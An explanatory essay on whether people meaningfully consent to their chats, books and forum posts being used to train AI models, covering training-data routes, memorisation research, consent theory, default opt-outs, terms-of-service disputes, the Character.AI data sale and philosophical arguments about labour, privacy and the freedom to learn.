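# Meaningful consent to AI training and the legitimacy of what models learn

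## What do consent and legitimacy mean, and how does people's material reach an AI model?

AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn from material that people made for other purposes, including books, web pages, forum threads, photographs, and conversations with the models themselves. Developers asked few of these people for permission. Some clicked through terms of service that mentioned training, and many others never heard that a company had copied their work. Doctors and medical researchers must meet a stricter standard called informed consent, in which a competent person gives permission voluntarily after hearing and understanding what matters to the decision. People disagree about whether AI training should meet that standard or a looser one, and about what a lack of permission means for a finished model.

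Three hypothetical examples show the main ways people's material reaches an AI model. A chatbot user talks to an AI assistant most evenings about work, a bad knee and a difficult sister, and the company keeps the conversations. A novelist published a book in 2009, and a copy is in a collection that strangers assembled from a pirate site. A forum poster spent ten years answering questions about old motorcycles on a platform that has since licensed its archive to an AI company.

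### Three routes into the training corpus

The training corpus is all the material from which a model learns. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources for the company's corpus: the public internet, third parties with which it has agreements, and its users, human trainers and researchers. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a disclosure required by California law, puts the size at trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and acknowledges that the data may include copyrighted works and personal information.

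Chatbot users' material reaches a model most directly, because the company already holds it. OpenAI trains on consumers' conversations unless they opt out. It leaves out business customers' data unless they opt in, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI erases deleted chats within 30 days, except those it has already separated from the user's account and identity or must keep for security or legal reasons. OpenAI is not the only company that trains on consumers' data by default. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane, 2026) examines the terms of six generative AI services as a consumer in the European Union would encounter them, and lists training on user data by default among the known problems.

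The novelist's book reached the model by a longer route. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* traces one such route through Books3, a set of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. The makers of the Pile, a larger dataset, combined Books3 with 21 other collections, partly because they wanted full-length books for "coherent storytelling". Developers could then download the Pile and train on it without dealing with an author or publisher. The Office warns that "publicly available" often means no more than "on the internet". It also notes that developers sometimes remove the author's or owner's name when they clean up text. This damages the data's provenance (the record of where it came from and on what terms) and makes it unclear whom to ask for permission.

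Anthropic, the maker of Claude, downloaded millions of books from pirate sites, and also bought used print copies in bulk and scanned them. Authors sued. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026, which comes to about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books. Authors or publishers had filed claims for about 91% of the titles. If the novelist's book is on the list, the novelist can collect money. But nobody has asked for permission, and the payment comes years after the copying.

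The forum poster's answers can reach a model twice, through scraping and through licensing. Scraping is the automatic copying of web pages in bulk, and OpenAI lists public forums among the sources it may use. A site can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, but only the platform controls that file, and Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) point out in *Can AI be Consentful?* that it has no legal force. Under a licence, the platform signs the agreement and receives the money, and the poster learns about it from the news.

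### What training takes from each of them

Most of the learning happens in pretraining, when a developer runs the very large general corpus through a model whose numerical weights start out random. The U.S. Copyright Office gives an example from *Pride and Prejudice*. The model receives "There are few" and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The correct one is "people", so the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make "people" more likely, then moves on to the next token. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, many facts, and what kinds of sentences tend to follow others.

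Pretraining uses the novelist's work as long stretches of edited prose in which page 200 depends on page 3. It uses the forum poster's messages as examples of how people explain things to one another, and as a source of information about carburettors. Neither person's writing matters much alone. Meta, which trains its own models, told the Office that a model needs the whole range of human language, "from casual banter, to literary prose, to scientific jargon".

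Post-training follows pre-training and uses much less data, which the developer chooses carefully. It turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and has a recognisable manner. Some of the data is preference data, meaning people's judgements of which of a model's answers are better. Chatbot users probably matter most at this stage, because their conversations show what people ask for and where answers let them down. The boundary between pre-training and post-training is loose, however. Apple, for instance, began with bulk web text and moved to licensed and higher-quality data in later stages of training, and the Office cautions that a label such as "pre-training" is not enough to tell which data a developer used or why.

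### Weights, and what can remain in them

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, with no separate section for any one novelist's work. OpenAI goes further and says that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on". It compares them to a teacher who has studied a subject and can explain it without reciting the textbook.

That is too strong as a general statement. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download against 200 books from Books3. They slid a window of 100 tokens along each book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the 50 individual tokens, so it falls quickly. A model that assigns 90% probability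 to each correct token would reproduce the passage only about 0.5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 50). They counted a passage as extracted if the probability reached 0.1%, which almost never happens unless the model has memorised the text. Most models had not memorised most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some nearly whole, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, and produced a near-perfect copy of the Harry Potter book from its opening words.

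Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, where a model's weights contain a passage, from extraction, where someone gets the passage out of the model. Litigants often confuse the two, but a model can memorise a passage that nobody has managed to extract. Researchers usually accept a match as evidence only if it is at least 50 tokens long, or roughly 37 words, because shorter matches may be coincidence. Cooper cites work by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, who recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT after some additional training. OpenAI conceded to the Copyright Office that some memorisation occurs, but described it as a rare and unintended fault.

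So the novelist's 2009 book has most likely left a diffuse trace in the model's weights and no readable copy, though only testing that model on that book could settle it. Such a trace is also hard to remove, which matters to anyone who later changes their mind.

### What consent does, and what makes it valid

Consent changes what other people may do. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, quoted in *Consent and its discontents* (Barn, 2025), writes that it turns "a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, says that valid consent releases someone from a duty. Someone who has no duty needs no release, which is why some people think AI training needs no consent at all. If learning from a published novel wrongs nobody, the novelist's permission isn't needed.

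The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* also explains that people consent to an act under some description of it. The forum poster agreed to let strangers read about carburettors. Whether that agreement covers training a commercial model depends on what the poster thought they were agreeing to, and ten years ago hardly anyone on a motorcycle forum was thinking about model training.

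*Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) sets out the five conditions bioethicists usually give for informed consent: competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, and the consent itself. Competence means being able to understand and decide, a condition that a child using the chatbot may not meet. Voluntariness rules out threats and other forms of control. Disclosure can't mean telling people everything, and courts have used different standards for how much is enough: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable person would want to know, or what this particular person would want to know.

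The consent itself is the condition that people most easily overlook. In a 1982 survey of American physicians that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26% connected informed consent with the patient's giving permission or agreeing. Most seem to have thought of it as explaining things. For Beauchamp and Faden, consent in the full sense is an intentional act that the person knows to be an authorisation, so going along with an arrangement is not enough. They distinguish this from institutional consent, which is any approval that satisfies the rules in force. The two can differ, as when a thoughtful sixteen-year-old authorises something but doesn't count under the rules, or an adult satisfies the rules by ticking a box without reading the terms and so authorises very little.

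Understanding is the condition that philosophers dispute, because patients and research participants often misunderstand what they have just been told. If valid consent requires them to grasp the purpose, risks and alternatives, much of ordinary medicine lacks it. Some philosophers therefore hold that a researcher need only take reasonable steps to disclose these things, so long as the participant has a rudimentary idea of what will happen. Dougherty thinks both views are too simple. He imagines a physician who fails to mention that removing the prostate causes sterility, and a patient who signs but would have refused had he known. The physician can't rely on the signature, because it resulted from the physician's own failure to put the patient in a good position to choose. But Dougherty also thinks a person can be too poorly placed to consent even when the other party has done all it could,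 so disclosure is not always enough.

If careful disclosure is enough for valid consent, a company could in principle obtain consent to AI training with a clear notice. If people must also understand what they are told, even a clear notice achieves little when nobody takes it in. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) defends a minimal requirement. As Dougherty summarises it, people must know that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are being asked to permit. A chatbot user who has no idea that pressing "continue" lets the company train on the conversation does not meet even this requirement.

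### Three things that resemble consent

A legal basis is a ground that data protection law accepts for using personal data, and consent is one of several. European law requires consent to be a clear affirmative act that is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. OpenAI relies on legitimate interests rather than consent for the personal information in its training data. This ground, found in European and UK law, lets a company use personal data without consent after weighing its own interests against those of the person. India's data protection act lists the situations in which consent is unnecessary and has no such balancing test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a company in India whose customers never agreed to training must therefore ask them for new consent, anonymise the data or not use it.

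A project can seek people's moral consent while relying on a separate legal ground to use their data. UK Biobank, which stores health data from half a million volunteers, asks them to consent to taking part but processes their data on other legal grounds. Barn argues that volunteers may well believe they are giving legal permission when they are not.

A licence is permission from the rights holder, who may not be the writer. The novelist's publisher may be able to grant one, and the forum platform already has. The AI company can therefore hold a valid licence to ten years of the poster's answers even though the poster agreed only to the platform's terms.

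Silence is the hardest of the three to judge, because sometimes it is consent. A patient who watches the nurse approach with a syringe and doesn't protest has consented tacitly, since both of them know what the silence means. Some people invoke "presumed consent" to defend taking organs from anyone who did not opt out before death. Critics say that no such shared convention exists there and that the consent is a fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that defenders of the policy can concede this and argue instead that the benefit to recipients is large enough to override the need for consent. AI developers who rely on opt-outs have the same two defences. They can say that a chatbot user who never opened the settings page agreed, which requires that the user knew what leaving it alone would mean, or they can say that training is valuable enough to go ahead without agreement.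 Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the other.

### Three senses of legitimacy

People who call a model illegitimate may be making any of three complaints. The first is about acquisition, or whether the developer obtained the data rightfully. The second is about use, or whether the developer and everyone else may rightfully use what the model learned. The third is about standing, or whether anyone gave the company the authority to decide which values a widely used system will have.

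The court in the Anthropic case judged how the company acquired books separately from how it used them. U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* summarises the June 2025 ruling, which was based on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The court held that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not, even where Anthropic later paid for authorised copies. The judge compared training to an aspiring writer who reads and memorises a great deal and then produces something new. On that view, the novelist has a good complaint about how Anthropic got the book, but no copyright complaint about what Claude learned from it. This is one trial court's ruling on one body of law, and the plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing text. Cooper and colleagues point out that a model which has memorised a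 book may itself be an infringing copy, in which case a court could order its destruction, as courts have done with bootleg DVDs.

Material can also be acquired properly but used wrongly. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a voice actor who records for a text-to-speech system and gives explicit permission for audiobooks. If the model later delivers a political endorsement in the actor's voice, that use is wrong even though the developer acquired the recordings properly.

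Standing, the authority to decide how a model answers everyone, is even further removed from consent. A developer might decide in post-training that its assistant will discuss assisted dying neutrally, or will steer people away from it, and hundreds of millions of people would then get their answers in that form. Even if every book were licensed and every rater who compared answers were willing and well paid, these contributors would have permitted only the use of their own work. They could not give the developer authority over everyone else, including people who wrote none of the corpus and now meet the assistant at school or at the doctor's. Likewise, a developer that took its values from a fair public vote would still owe the novelist an answer about the pirated copy.

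## What do people agree to when they accept terms of service?

Of the three people in the examples, only the chatbot user could have read terms that mention AI training before handing anything over. If that user gave permission, it was through clickwrap, which means agreeing to online terms by clicking a button or ticking a box, usually as a condition of using the service. If clickwrap can ever authorise training, it should do so here, because the company briefly has the user's attention and offers a way to say no.

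### The switch, and what it doesn't reach

Training is on by default for people who use ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, they can turn it off by opening Settings, choosing Data controls and switching off "Improve the model for everyone". They keep their chat history, and the change takes seconds for someone who knows the setting exists. But the label doesn't refer to training or conversations, so a user who comes across it by accident may not realise what it controls.

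OpenAI may still train on some of a user's conversations after the user switches the setting off. Its promise covers only new conversations, not what the user typed last year. If the user later gives an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. If the chatbot user opts out in March and gives a thumbs up in April to advice about the bad knee, OpenAI may train on everything in that conversation, including anything about the sister. Voice mode and the working environments in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, have their own controls. OpenAI may also use the content of sessions in Daybreak, a programme for more sensitive work, whatever the setting, which it says helps it guard against cyber misuse.

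Anthropic's opt-out covers more past chats. When a user turns training off, Anthropic excludes both new chats and stored older ones from future training runs. The data stays in models already trained and in any training already under way. Anthropic may still use conversations flagged by its safety classifiers to train its internal safety models. It never uses "incognito" chats to improve Claude, even for people who have left training on. Anthropic keeps the data of people who allow training for five years, against 30 days for those who decline. Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reports that new users are asked whether to allow training when they sign up, with the answer already set to yes.

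*Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most other major chatbots also train on consumers' conversations by default. Meta can already train on ordinary users' public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and whether those users can object depends on where they live. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) describes a form on which British and European users explain why they object, and at least two of them received an email approving the objection. Cole, who has American accounts, could not find the option until the connection was routed through London. Clicking on it then led to an error message saying that the form was only for people in certain regions.

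### Terms that change after the click

The settings above may change, since companies generally reserve the right to revise their terms. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on Claude users' chats only if they had switched training on. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, records the change to a policy under which Anthropic could train on chats unless users switched it off. Existing users had to choose a setting to keep using Claude, which is better than changing the terms without telling them. But someone who chose Claude in 2024 because it left chats alone by default no longer had that default.

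Meta attempted a much bigger change in October 2026, with new commercial terms for businesses that run pages, advertise or send marketing messages on its platforms. The terms, due to take effect on 30 October, let Meta collect the content of any website associated with a business account with automated software and use it to "provide, develop, improve, research, train" its products. Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers journalism, first reported the terms on 15 October after asking three legal experts to read them. Heer (2026), in *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, found no way for a business to opt out short of deleting its account. The next day News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' trade group, called the terms "outrageous and probably illegal".

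Meta deleted the word "train" that same day and limited the permitted uses to "advertising and business products", but this did not reassure the legal experts. According to the Nieman Lab report that Heer (2026) quotes in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*, the revised terms still allowed broad scraping, possibly even where a site's robots.txt file disallowed it. Cole also thought the new wording left Meta plenty of room to develop products from what it scraped.

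Tameez and Deck (2026) report in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* that on 23 October, a week after the deletion, Meta postponed the new terms to 20 November. On 28 October it promised to consult publishers. Over the following days, courts in Norway and Brazil temporarily blocked the terms, and Britain's competition regulator opened an investigation. On 5 November Meta paused the changes indefinitely and left its existing terms in force.

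Meta insisted throughout that people had misunderstood it. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the company wanted accurate information about products for sale on other websites, for use in ads and recommendations, and was not changing how it used web crawlers. That may well have been the plan, but the terms allowed much more, and a business that clicked "accept" would have had only Stone's posts on X to assure it that Meta would not go further.

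The people who accepted the terms would also often have been giving permission for other people's work. If the motorcycle forum has a Facebook page, its owner's click could have covered ten years of the forum poster's answers. *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (Ortutay and Ciobanu, 2026) quotes Maria Pallante, head of the Association of American Publishers, who holds that Meta implicitly admitted in its terms that it needs permission to use creative works, then used its market power to compel that permission. Her first claim goes a little far, because a cautious company may ask for permission it doesn't think it needs (whether the law requires consent is a separate matter). Her second seems right to me, because the only alternative to accepting the contract was leaving Facebook.

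### When the data gets a new owner

The company that holds users' data may change even if the terms stay the same. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell substantially all its assets (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), which included its users' chats. In *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, Rijo (2026) found that the company's draft contract contained none of the nine conditions that the attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, D.C. had set for the sale.

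On 16 November, Character.AI filed a signed $10 million sale contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm that was three days old. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the sale depended on a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI gave the buyer assurances about users' privacy consents, but these lapsed on the day the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy rules for the period after that.

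By late November, 42 attorneys general were asking the bankruptcy court to intervene in the sale of Character.AI's user data, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. In some chats, people had told "therapist" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and each chat came with the user's profile and IP address. In its privacy policy, the company had told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The states objected that the buyer would be free to ignore both that policy and requests to delete data.

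Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of more than $32 million for the platform, the brand and the AI models. Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that user information moves with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories, and that no under-18 accounts or their data will transfer. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

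The company is right that someone who has talked to the same character for two years probably wants the history to survive, and leaving out minors is a real concession. But keeping a service running doesn't require the right to train new models on users' old private chats, and the contract that the states objected to did not separate the two. Users had agreed to let one company, with one published policy, hold their chats. It is hard to see how that agreement could also authorise whatever a firm that did not yet exist might want to do with them.

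### Does anyone read the terms?

Users may not notice the risk of a sale or a change of terms even when the small print discloses it. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested how many people read the terms by inviting 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a social network they had made up. One clause in its terms of service let NameDrop share users' data with the National Security Agency and their employers, and another required their first-born child as payment. About 93% accepted the terms, and 98% did not mention either clause when asked about their concerns. A "quick join" button let people skip the separate privacy policy, and 74% used it.

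NameDrop's terms ran to 4,316 words, which would take a little over 17 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, an ordinary adult speed. The students spent 51 seconds on average, enough time to read about 212 words, or 5% of the document. OpenAI's help page about its data controls is about 1,000 words long and takes four minutes to read. That page explains only the controls, so a user would have to read the contract and the privacy policy as well.

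Students in a university study may trust what they're shown more than they would trust a stranger's website, so 98% could be a little high. But people seem to read no more outside the laboratory. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those left too quickly to have read much of it.

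In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor showed why people might give up reading privacy policies. They measured the policies of popular websites, found a median length of about 2,500 words, and multiplied the reading time by the number of different sites an American visits in a year. Reading every policy once would take each person about 201 hours a year. They valued the lost time at $781 billion a year nationwide.

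The 201-hour estimate is a weak excuse for not reading a chatbot's terms, because most people use one or two chatbots and could read the terms of both in an evening. The estimate matters much more for everything else a person has posted, on every platform that might license or lose its archive.

Chatbot users who read a privacy policy carefully may still not learn what happens to their chats. Jennifer King and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, analysed the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law. The policies often left out essential information, so the researchers could say only that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default and that four appeared to include children's chats. If researchers can't establish what a company does with a child's conversations,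 parents have little chance of doing so. Zhen Tao and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, compared successive versions of the policies of 11 AI providers and found that they had become longer but remained vague.

### Three ways for a click to fail

Consent can also fail for reasons other than not reading the terms. The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), describe three defects that can leave consent legally effective but morally weak. Consent is unwitting when people don't understand the agreement, the technology or the likely consequences. It is coerced when refusing would mean too great a loss. It is incapacitated when the person cannot give valid consent, as with young children.

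The obvious objection to a setting that is on by default is that people may consent without realising it. A ChatGPT user who has never opened Data controls may not know that there was a decision to make, in which case their consent fails even Millum and Bromwich's minimal test. Claude's sign-up screen does better, because the user at least sees the question, but it can't do much to make them understand the consequences. Hardly anyone pressing "continue" knows that models can memorise passages, or that opting out later doesn't change models that have already been trained. Knowing this could affect what people type as well as whether they agree, since some people behave differently once they know that they are training an AI.

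The charge of coercion mostly fails against the chatbots, because both OpenAI and Anthropic let people refuse training and keep using the service. That is much more choice than most clickwrap agreements offer. The charge is much stronger against Meta's commercial terms. A newspaper or small shop that depends on Facebook for its customers can't easily leave, and the publishers who won the Norwegian injunction say the court agreed with them about Meta's dominant position. American Instagram users fall in between. They can stop posting publicly, but for an illustrator who finds clients there, that is close to giving up the business.

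Of the defects in users' consent, incapacity is the hardest for companies to excuse, because they often know or could guess that a user lacks capacity. Character.AI had over two million American accounts belonging to minors. OpenAI lets a parent or guardian control the training setting on a linked teenager's account, which helps if the parent has linked the account and found the setting. Adults in crisis are a harder case because the law treats a suicidal adult typing to a "therapist" chatbot as able to accept terms of service. I doubt many doctors would accept a person's consent to a research study in that state.

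### The case for leaving it as it is

Clickwrap is more defensible than its reputation suggests. OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT in anything like its present form if it had to negotiate with each user. Standard terms make the service cheaper to provide, and much of the saving goes to people who use it for free.

Skipping the terms can be reasonable. One person's chats make almost no difference to a model and probably carry little risk of harm to that person, so the terms may not be worth 17 minutes of reading. In *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?* (2016), Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler asked Americans about email providers that scan messages automatically. People found the practice intrusive, but only 35% would pay anything for a version of their email without it, and the median amount those people would pay was about $15 a year. Some of the others may have felt that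 they shouldn't have to pay for privacy. Still, many people who complain about data use would apparently not give up much to stop it.

Economists also argue that a few careful readers can protect everyone else, because a company that writes outrageous terms will lose those readers as customers. Bakos and colleagues found far too few readers for this to work in software shops. In the Meta case, however, a handful of journalists and lawyers read the terms, and Meta withdrew them within three weeks. This is the best evidence I know of that a few readers can protect the rest. But the people protected included publishers, who had trade associations, lawyers and a court case in Norway. Chatbot users have no such organisation, and the 42 attorneys general who took up the cause of Character.AI's users did so after the chats were for sale.

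Anyone who objects to AI training can switch it off in under a minute, so leaving it on could arguably count as agreement.

People tend to stay with the default. Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse, in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), asked people who had completed an online health survey whether they could be contacted about more surveys. 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to say yes, and 96% stayed in when they had to tick a box to say no. The wording changed along with the default, so the default may not explain the whole difference, but about half the group seems to have given whichever answer the form favored. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues, in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), pooled 58 studies covering more than 73,000 people and found a fairly large average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, though it varied a lot between studies.

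In *(Un)informed Consent*, Christine Utz and colleagues (2019) found a more extreme result when they showed different cookie notices to more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They estimated that fewer than 0.1% would actively agree to all third-party cookies if every box started empty. None of these experiments concerned AI training. I would not want to guess what share of ChatGPT users would switch training on if it were off by default, but it would very likely be much smaller than the share who now leave it on.

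This evidence does not show that people secretly object. People who don't care will also keep the default, whichever way it is set, and the experiments can't distinguish them from people who never noticed the question. The switch gives a real choice to people who know about it and use it, and their refusals are meaningful, but OpenAI learns almost nothing from the millions who leave it alone. If those users are indifferent, that may be a decent argument for going ahead without consent, but a company that makes this argument should stop saying that they agreed.

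Companies could easily learn more about what users want by requiring them to choose at sign-up between two equal buttons, "train on my chats" and "don't train on my chats", with neither selected in advance. Users who don't care would lose a second or two. OpenAI already goes further for business customers by not training on their data unless they opt in, so it evidently can run a service on those terms when the customer is in a position to insist.

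## Does AI training need anyone's consent?

Indifference would hardly matter if training wronged nobody. Consent releases someone from a duty, so anyone who thinks AI companies need it has to say which duty the companies breach by training without it. Artists usually say that the companies take their labour, while privacy scholars say that the companies move personal information out of the setting in which people shared it. Neither answer covers everyone whose work is in the corpus, since a novelist would rely on the argument about labour and a forum poster on the one about privacy.

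### Training as taking labour

Artists who protest against image generators often call them theft, and Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, looks for a sense in which that is true. It can't be theft in the sense of an art heist, because the artist still has every file. Protesters also accuse the generators of plagiarism, but Goetze thinks their central complaint is that developers steal creative labour. The defence of this complaint draws on John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that people come to own things by working on them. It goes roughly like this:

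1. People have a claim over what they make by their own labour, so others need permission to exploit it.
2. Developers exploit artists' labour, because an image generator can't learn without artists' images.
3. Developers didn't get permission.
4. So developers wrongfully took the artists' labour.

Few people dispute the third premise. Automated crawlers gathered more than five billion captioned images from the web for LAION-5B, a dataset used to train several image generators. Goetze objects to this way of collecting images, so the charge would not apply to a model trained only on public-domain pictures or the work of willing artists.

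The first premise is much harder to defend, because artists constantly exploit one another's labour. Every writer of country-house murders, for example, draws on Agatha Christie's work without having asked permission. Goetze replies that image generators differ from human borrowers because they create distributive injustice, systematically violate consent and the norms of respect that go with it, and repeat a colonial pattern of extraction.

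The appeal to consent is nearly circular, since the question was why a developer needs consent when a human imitator doesn't. The argument about distribution is stronger. A generator draws on the common stock of pictures faster than any person can, and the people who lose work include animators in East Asia who were already badly paid. But this argument supports helping displaced artists at least as well as it supports asking permission, because illustrators whose pictures were never in the dataset also lose commissions.

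The novelist has a good claim under this argument, having spent years on a book that was for sale. The forum poster also worked, over ten years, but gave the answers away and never expected readers to pay. Locke doesn't rule out such gifts. The poster can still fairly resent that the platform later sold the answers.

### Privacy in public places

In *The Great Scrape* (2025), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog make an argument that suits the poster better. They reject the assumption that anyone may take whatever is publicly available. People keep some privacy interest in information that others can see, and privacy law already protects some of that information. Scraping harms this interest because a company collects the information in bulk, for a new purpose, without telling anyone. Solove and Hartzog conclude that scraping conflicts with nearly every main principle of privacy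 law, including fairness, transparency, consent and limits on secondary use.

Suppose the forum poster mentioned a street name in 2014, a divorce in 2017 and a wrist operation in 2019. Each remark was harmless among the regulars, but a company that holds all three knows a good deal about the poster, who never decided to tell a company any of it.

This argument shows that scraping personal information needs a justification, but not that it needs consent. Solove and Hartzog themselves acknowledge that scraping makes web search, archives and valuable research possible, and the people who posted the information weren't asked to consent to those uses either.

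Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why search might be acceptable and training not. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and later work, she argues that privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting it came from. Describing such a movement requires specifying who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Suppose a patient tells a doctor in confidence about a bad knee. The doctor may tell a surgeon, but telling the patient's employer would break the norm because it changes both the recipient and the terms.

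The poster described the wrist operation to help other riders choose better handlebars. When the platform licenses the archive, a company pays to receive the same information about the same person. By Nissenbaum's test, that breaches the forum's norms, at least at first sight. A search engine also copies the post, but it sends riders to the thread, which is much closer to what the poster intended.

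The words "at first sight" matter because Nissenbaum allows a new practice to replace an old norm if it better serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting. A motorcycle forum exists to help people fix motorcycles, and a model that explains carburettors at any hour arguably does that. But it may also lead people to stop posting on the forum. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), found that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. If the same happens to motorcycle forums, training on the archive damages the setting that produced it, and the poster's complaint becomes much stronger.

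These arguments give little support to the novelist, who wanted strangers to read the book and filled it with invented people. A memoirist would have a stronger case, because a memoir describes real people.

### If people may learn, why not companies?

The most common reply to the artists is that they have always learned from one another without asking. Bozenhard (2026) notes in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* that the philosopher Shoemaker emphasises how common, and perhaps unavoidable, it is for artists to draw inspiration from other people's work and imitate features of their style. On this view, training a model to extract patterns from a novel does nothing to the novelist that an admiring younger writer doesn't do, and a right strong enough to stop the training would also stop the younger writer. The novelist may well lose sales, but hand weavers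 also lost sales when power looms arrived, and the loom owners hadn't stolen anything from them.

This reply assumes that the model contains patterns and no copies. That is probably true for the novelist's book, but it is false for the few books that some models have memorised nearly whole.

*Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* (Perault, 2026) turns the same thought into the principle that people who can lawfully access information may read it, analyse it and build on it. Perault wrote this for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and would save a lot of money if the principle held. The argument still deserves an answer. If lawful access brings a freedom to learn, and training is a way of learning, then developers need nobody's permission to train on what they can lawfully access.

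The word "lawfully" excludes the novelist's pirated copy, and a court has treated the piracy and the training as separate matters. One objection to the second premise, that training is a way of learning, is that freedom to learn belongs to people, and it isn't obvious that a company's software has the same freedom. But a historian who uses a computer to trace the word "railway" through ten thousand Victorian novels has wronged no living novelist, and few people would think otherwise if the novels were recent. The historian doesn't lose the freedom to learn by using a machine, though it is hard to say at what point a bigger machine and a commercial purpose would change that.

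*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new right for copyright holders over AI training, partly because AI systems can process such vast amounts of material. Scale does change what people owe each other in other areas of life. Anyone may pick blackberries from a hedge, but if a firm stripped every hedge in the county, the neighbours would soon make rules about it. *Why training AI can't be IP theft* (2025) objects that such a "learning right" would let people look at a work while forbidding them to use it in making something new. The worry is that publishers who owned this right would soon extend it from machines to people.

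### McIntyre's two arguments and Bozenhard's reply

James McIntyre, in *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026), looks for a right that would let creators stop the AI company from learning from their works, but not the younger writer. His first argument, as Bozenhard reports it, starts from patents, which give their owners more control than copyrights do because they cover use as well as copying. If creators had a moral right of this kind over their works, they could in principle forbid anyone to learn from them. When the learner is human, freedom of thought would usually outweigh that right. But an AI model has no moral status and therefore no freedom of thought, so nothing would outweigh the creators' right to forbid training.

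McIntyre himself doubts the starting point, since it isn't clear that writing a book gives anyone so much control over it. The argument also overlooks that defenders of training are defending the freedom of thought of the people who build models and the people who ask them questions, not that of the models. The historian's software has no moral status either, and this lack of status doesn't settle how much the developers' freedom counts. Perhaps it counts for little here, because building a commercial product is so far from thinking, but it still has to be weighed.

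McIntyre prefers his second argument, which needs no extraordinary right. The owner of a website may let readers in and forbid the crawlers that collect training data, just as the owner of an art gallery may let visitors in and forbid cameras. Art students can still learn from the paintings, so the rule restricts a copying tool without restricting anyone's learning. This is a neat answer to Shoemaker, and it fits how most people think about property.

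Its drawback is that the right belongs to the gallery. McIntyre accepts this, and suggests that creators can sometimes use their leverage to negotiate with the proprietor for protection. Bozenhard thinks only a famous few could. Most artists depend on galleries for buyers and reputation, and they depend in the same way on the platforms where they now show their work. The proprietor may also be the company doing the training, as Meta is with public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007.

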